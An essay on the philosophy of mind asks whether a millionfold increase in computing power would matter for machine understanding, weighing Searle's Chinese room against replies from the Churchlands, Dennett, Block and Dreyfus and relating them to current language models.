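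Searle proposed building a conscious machine by finding out how the brain causes consciousness and then making something with the same power to cause it, as engineers did with the artificial heart. Faster computers might well help with the first step. Searle himself called the computer a powerful tool for studying the mind. So even if he was right about programs, a millionfold increase in computing power could remove an obstacle to building a machine that understands, although the machine's understanding would not come from its program.

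### Does the whole room understand?

The most common reply to Searle, known as the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored characters and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Kurzweil made the same point by saying that he understands English although none of his neurons does.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say that he would now contain two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle objected that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. The only reason to say that the Chinese system understands is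 that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

That is a fair objection, but Searle also relies on our confidence that the man would understand nothing, and the size of the task weakens that confidence. Suppose the rule book is a language model with a trillion parameters. Memorising it at one parameter a second would take about 32,000 years. Each token takes about two trillion operations, or 63,000 years at one a second, so a reply of 30 tokens would take 1.9 million years. Searle said that he never meant that anyone could do this, and that even billions of steps of symbol manipulation don't add up to meaning. He may be right, but nobody can imagine the task clearly enough to be sure what the man, or the system he had become, would understand.

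### A magnet in a dark room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked this reliance on intuition with a parody. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, went back to 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagined a critic who argues like Searle:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
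3. Forces by themselves are not enough for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

To support the third premise, the critic describes a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. If Maxwell is right, the man is making electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch black. Maxwell would correctly answer that the waves are there, but their frequency is about 10^15 times too low for anyone to see them. The critic would no doubt reply that frequency has nothing to do with it.

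Someone who does one sum a second is also about 10^15 times slower than an H200 chip, so the man in the Chinese room is about as far from a modern computer in speed as the waved magnet is from visible light in frequency. The magnet example also shows how a millionfold increase could be progress that nobody notices. A magnet moving up and down once a second, sped up a million times, would give off waves in the AM radio band. The room would still look dark, although the frequency would have risen by six of the fifteen factors of ten needed to reach visible light.

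The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they objected that his third premise is almost the same as his conclusion, and that nobody knew enough about how brains produce meaning to be sure the premise was true. They also doubted that larger computers running hand-written rules would ever think, because they considered that design unsuited to thinking, and they had more hope for networks organised more like the brain. They estimated that a fair version of the Chinese gym would need about 10^14 people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. If someone built it and it copied the brain's connections faithfully, they thought we should presume that it would think.

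Searle replied that the comparison with light fails. Electromagnetic waves are physical causes of what we see, while symbols have no physical powers except to bring about the next step of a program. The hardware has other physical powers, but supporters of strong AI say that the hardware doesn't matter. He added that a bored man in the room could decide that the symbols stood for chess moves, and someone at the window could read them as stock-market predictions, so the symbols themselves have no definite meaning.

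The reply about causes is weaker than it looks, because a *running* program is a physical process. When a chess computer moves a robot arm, the way its program has organised the electronics helps cause the arm to pick up the rook and not the bishop. The point about chess and the stock market is much harder to accept for millions of pages of consistent conversation than for ten symbols, because almost any other reading of those pages would soon turn into nonsense. But Searle would say that a person outside the machine supplies even the one reading that fits.

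### The same program, a million times slower

Daniel Dennett (1987) gives speed a more direct role. In *Fast Thinking*, he compares two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. They compute the same function, so in one sense they have the same abilities, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. A driver who normally takes half a second to brake would take almost six days at a millionth of the speed. Dennett calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

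He means speed relative to the surroundings. If everything in the universe happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. Still, if he is right, a millionfold increase in speed could by itself give a machine an important power it lacked before.

Dennett was less sure that electronics could ever be fast enough. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. One H200 chip now performs about 10^15 a second. Dennett also thought it possible, though unlikely, that each neuron does much of its computing with molecules inside the cell, which could make the brain's true figure far higher. By Carlsmith's estimates, though, a machine a million times faster than one H200 would very probably be fast enough.

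In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle replied that Dennett had missed the point of the room argument, which is about meaning, and was assuming that a system that behaves as if it had mental states must have them. Searle seems right that speed and understanding are separable. If a woman's thoughts slowed down a thousandfold, she would be helpless in traffic, but she might still understand the letter she was reading. Dennett's argument is much better as an account of practical intelligence, where it gives a strong reason to think speed is more than a convenience.

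### A machine that stores every reply

Ned Block agreed with Searle that behaviour isn't enough, but his reason allows for intelligent computers. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour. A huge team of programmers has listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it searches for a conversation that matches everything said so far.

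Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only passes each one's moves to the other. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. A machine that could learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people had built it.

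How big would the table be? Block uses rough figures:

1. There are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10^15 of them make sense.
2. An hour's conversation contains perhaps 100 sentences.
3. The number of possible conversations is then (10^15)^100, or 10^1500.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if the machine could store a whole conversation on each atom, it could hold every possible conversation only up to a length of five sentences. A million times more storage would add less than half a sentence to that length. Block mentions a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the questioner might say. The number of possibilities then depends only on the questioner's 50 sentences, but it is still 10^750.

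A language model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. It can talk for much longer than an hour. It may have memorised many passages, but it can't work mainly the way Block's machine does.

Aaronson describes how several writers used this difference in size against Searle. They said that the Chinese room misleads us by suggesting something as simple as a giant table, which would indeed understand nothing but could never exist. To explain how a compact, efficient program could pass the same test, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. On this view, efficiency is part of what makes a system intelligent, so a system could lack a mind because it is astronomically larger than another that behaves identically and has one.

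Aaronson finds this idea "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to endorse it. He argues against Penrose that if no computer could pass for a person, it must be because every program able to do so is impossibly large or slow, and nobody is close to proving that. He also reports that the mathematician Gil Kalai suggested an efficient program might exist but take impossibly long to find. Van Rooij and colleagues later claimed to prove something close to this.

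If efficiency matters in this way, unlimited storage could be a drawback, much as Neil Lawrence suspects unlimited communication might be. But a millionfold increase would still leave a model far too small to look everything up.

Block has two answers to the objection about size. First, he was attacking a definition of intelligence, so he needs only a logically possible machine, even one that could never fit in the universe. Second, he doubts that efficiency is enough. He imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation, yet he thinks the computer would be calculating the motion of particles, not thinking. This machine is much less convincing than the first as an example of a machine that doesn't think. The table contains nothing that resembles reasoning, while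 a complete simulation of a person would reproduce every stage of that person's reasoning, and many people would consider it the best possible candidate for a thinking program.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* denies that the table behaves like a person, and attributes its failure to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. Block had considered one such difference in behaviour, that the table can't discuss news from after the programmers finished it. He replied that someone stranded on a desert island can't discuss recent news either, and is no less intelligent for that.

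### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Hubert Dreyfus was criticising particular methods when he compared AI with climbing a tree to reach the moon, though the comparison sounds like Searle's argument. He began writing about AI in the 1960s, when programs were solving algebra problems and playing draughts, and researchers treated each success as a step towards human intelligence. He saw a pattern of quick early results on simple tasks followed by slow progress on harder ones.

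Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people depend on a vast background of unspoken knowledge and on a sense of which parts of it matter at the moment. He thought both came from having a body, with needs and skills, and from growing up among other people. One program of the 1970s answered questions about a customer who storms out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger. It could infer that the customer hadn't eaten the hamburger because its programmers had written down what usually happens in restaurants. But they couldn't write down everything a diner takes for granted, such as the fact that people eat with their mouths.

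More power didn't solve this problem for the programs of the time, because their method was wrong. Churchland and Churchland recall that by the early 1980s faster machines with more memory were bringing smaller and smaller gains. Signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet programs took far longer than a real visual system to recognise objects. Giving a program more facts made things worse, because it had to search through more of them to find the relevant ones.

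Unlike Searle, Dreyfus made claims that could be tested, and the results have been mixed. Language models easily answer questions about hamburgers and ears, and they learned to do so from examples rather than hand-written rules. That supports his diagnosis of what was wrong with early AI, but it counts against his belief that common sense depends on having a body, because these models have none. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, were more hopeful about neural networks but doubted that a network could generalise as people do unless it shared their bodies, needs and culture. The brothers would have expected AI's continuing weakness at physical skills, but not its success with everyday language.

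### Language models and the old arguments

Searle's argument applies to a language model as much as to any other program. The model is a neural network, but it runs on chips as a long series of additions and multiplications that a person could in principle do by hand. Whether philosophers think these models can understand depends largely on whether they judge understanding by behaviour, inner workings or physical make-up.

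In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems such as ChatGPT understand language and have beliefs and intentions, because this best explains what the systems do when they answer questions and make suggestions. They deny that a low-level description, such as "it only predicts the next token", could settle the question on its own. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current AI already has general intelligence by reasonable standards. All of these writers would count it as relevant evidence if a larger model could do more of what people do.

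In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz look inside the models instead. They say a model has one kind of understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact procedure that connects them. Neel Nanda and colleagues observed this shift in a well-known experiment, in which they trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, using about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those sums and got the others wrong. After much more training on the same sums, it found a general method based on waves and got almost all of the others right.

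In that experiment, extra computing power and no new data turned something like Block's table into something that worked out its answers. If Block is right that inner workings matter, then computing power can make a difference in kind. The example is tiny, and longer training doesn't always have this effect, but researchers can check for it in larger models by examining the procedures those models use.

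Others think that neither behaviour nor computation is enough. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If so, a larger model could imitate a conscious being better without being any closer to consciousness. This leaves open whether a system could understand something without being conscious of it. Feser's 2026 objection to treating intelligence as a functional property is closer to Searle's, since Feser denies that doing the right things is ever enough.

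| View | Would a millionfold increase matter? | What evidence could change the view? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searle: a program alone never understands | No | No test of what a program can do |
| Churchland and Churchland: it depends on the right organisation | Only in the right kind of network | Brain research, and what different networks can do |
| Dennett: intelligence includes responding in time | Yes, if the machine was too slow before | Performance in the real world |
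| Block: it depends on how the system produces its behaviour | Only if it changes the inner workings | Examination of those workings |
| Dreyfus: rules can't replace background knowledge and skill | Not with the wrong method | Performance in unfamiliar everyday situations |

Searle regarded his third premise as a logical truth, so he didn't expect any experiment to bear on it. Brain research might show which other kinds of machine could understand, but it wouldn't persuade him that running a program is enough. He also admitted in his review of Kurzweil that he could no more prove that a computer isn't conscious than prove that his chair isn't. Since no performance could count against his view, the mistakes that language models make don't support it, although they are evidence for Dreyfus or Marcus.
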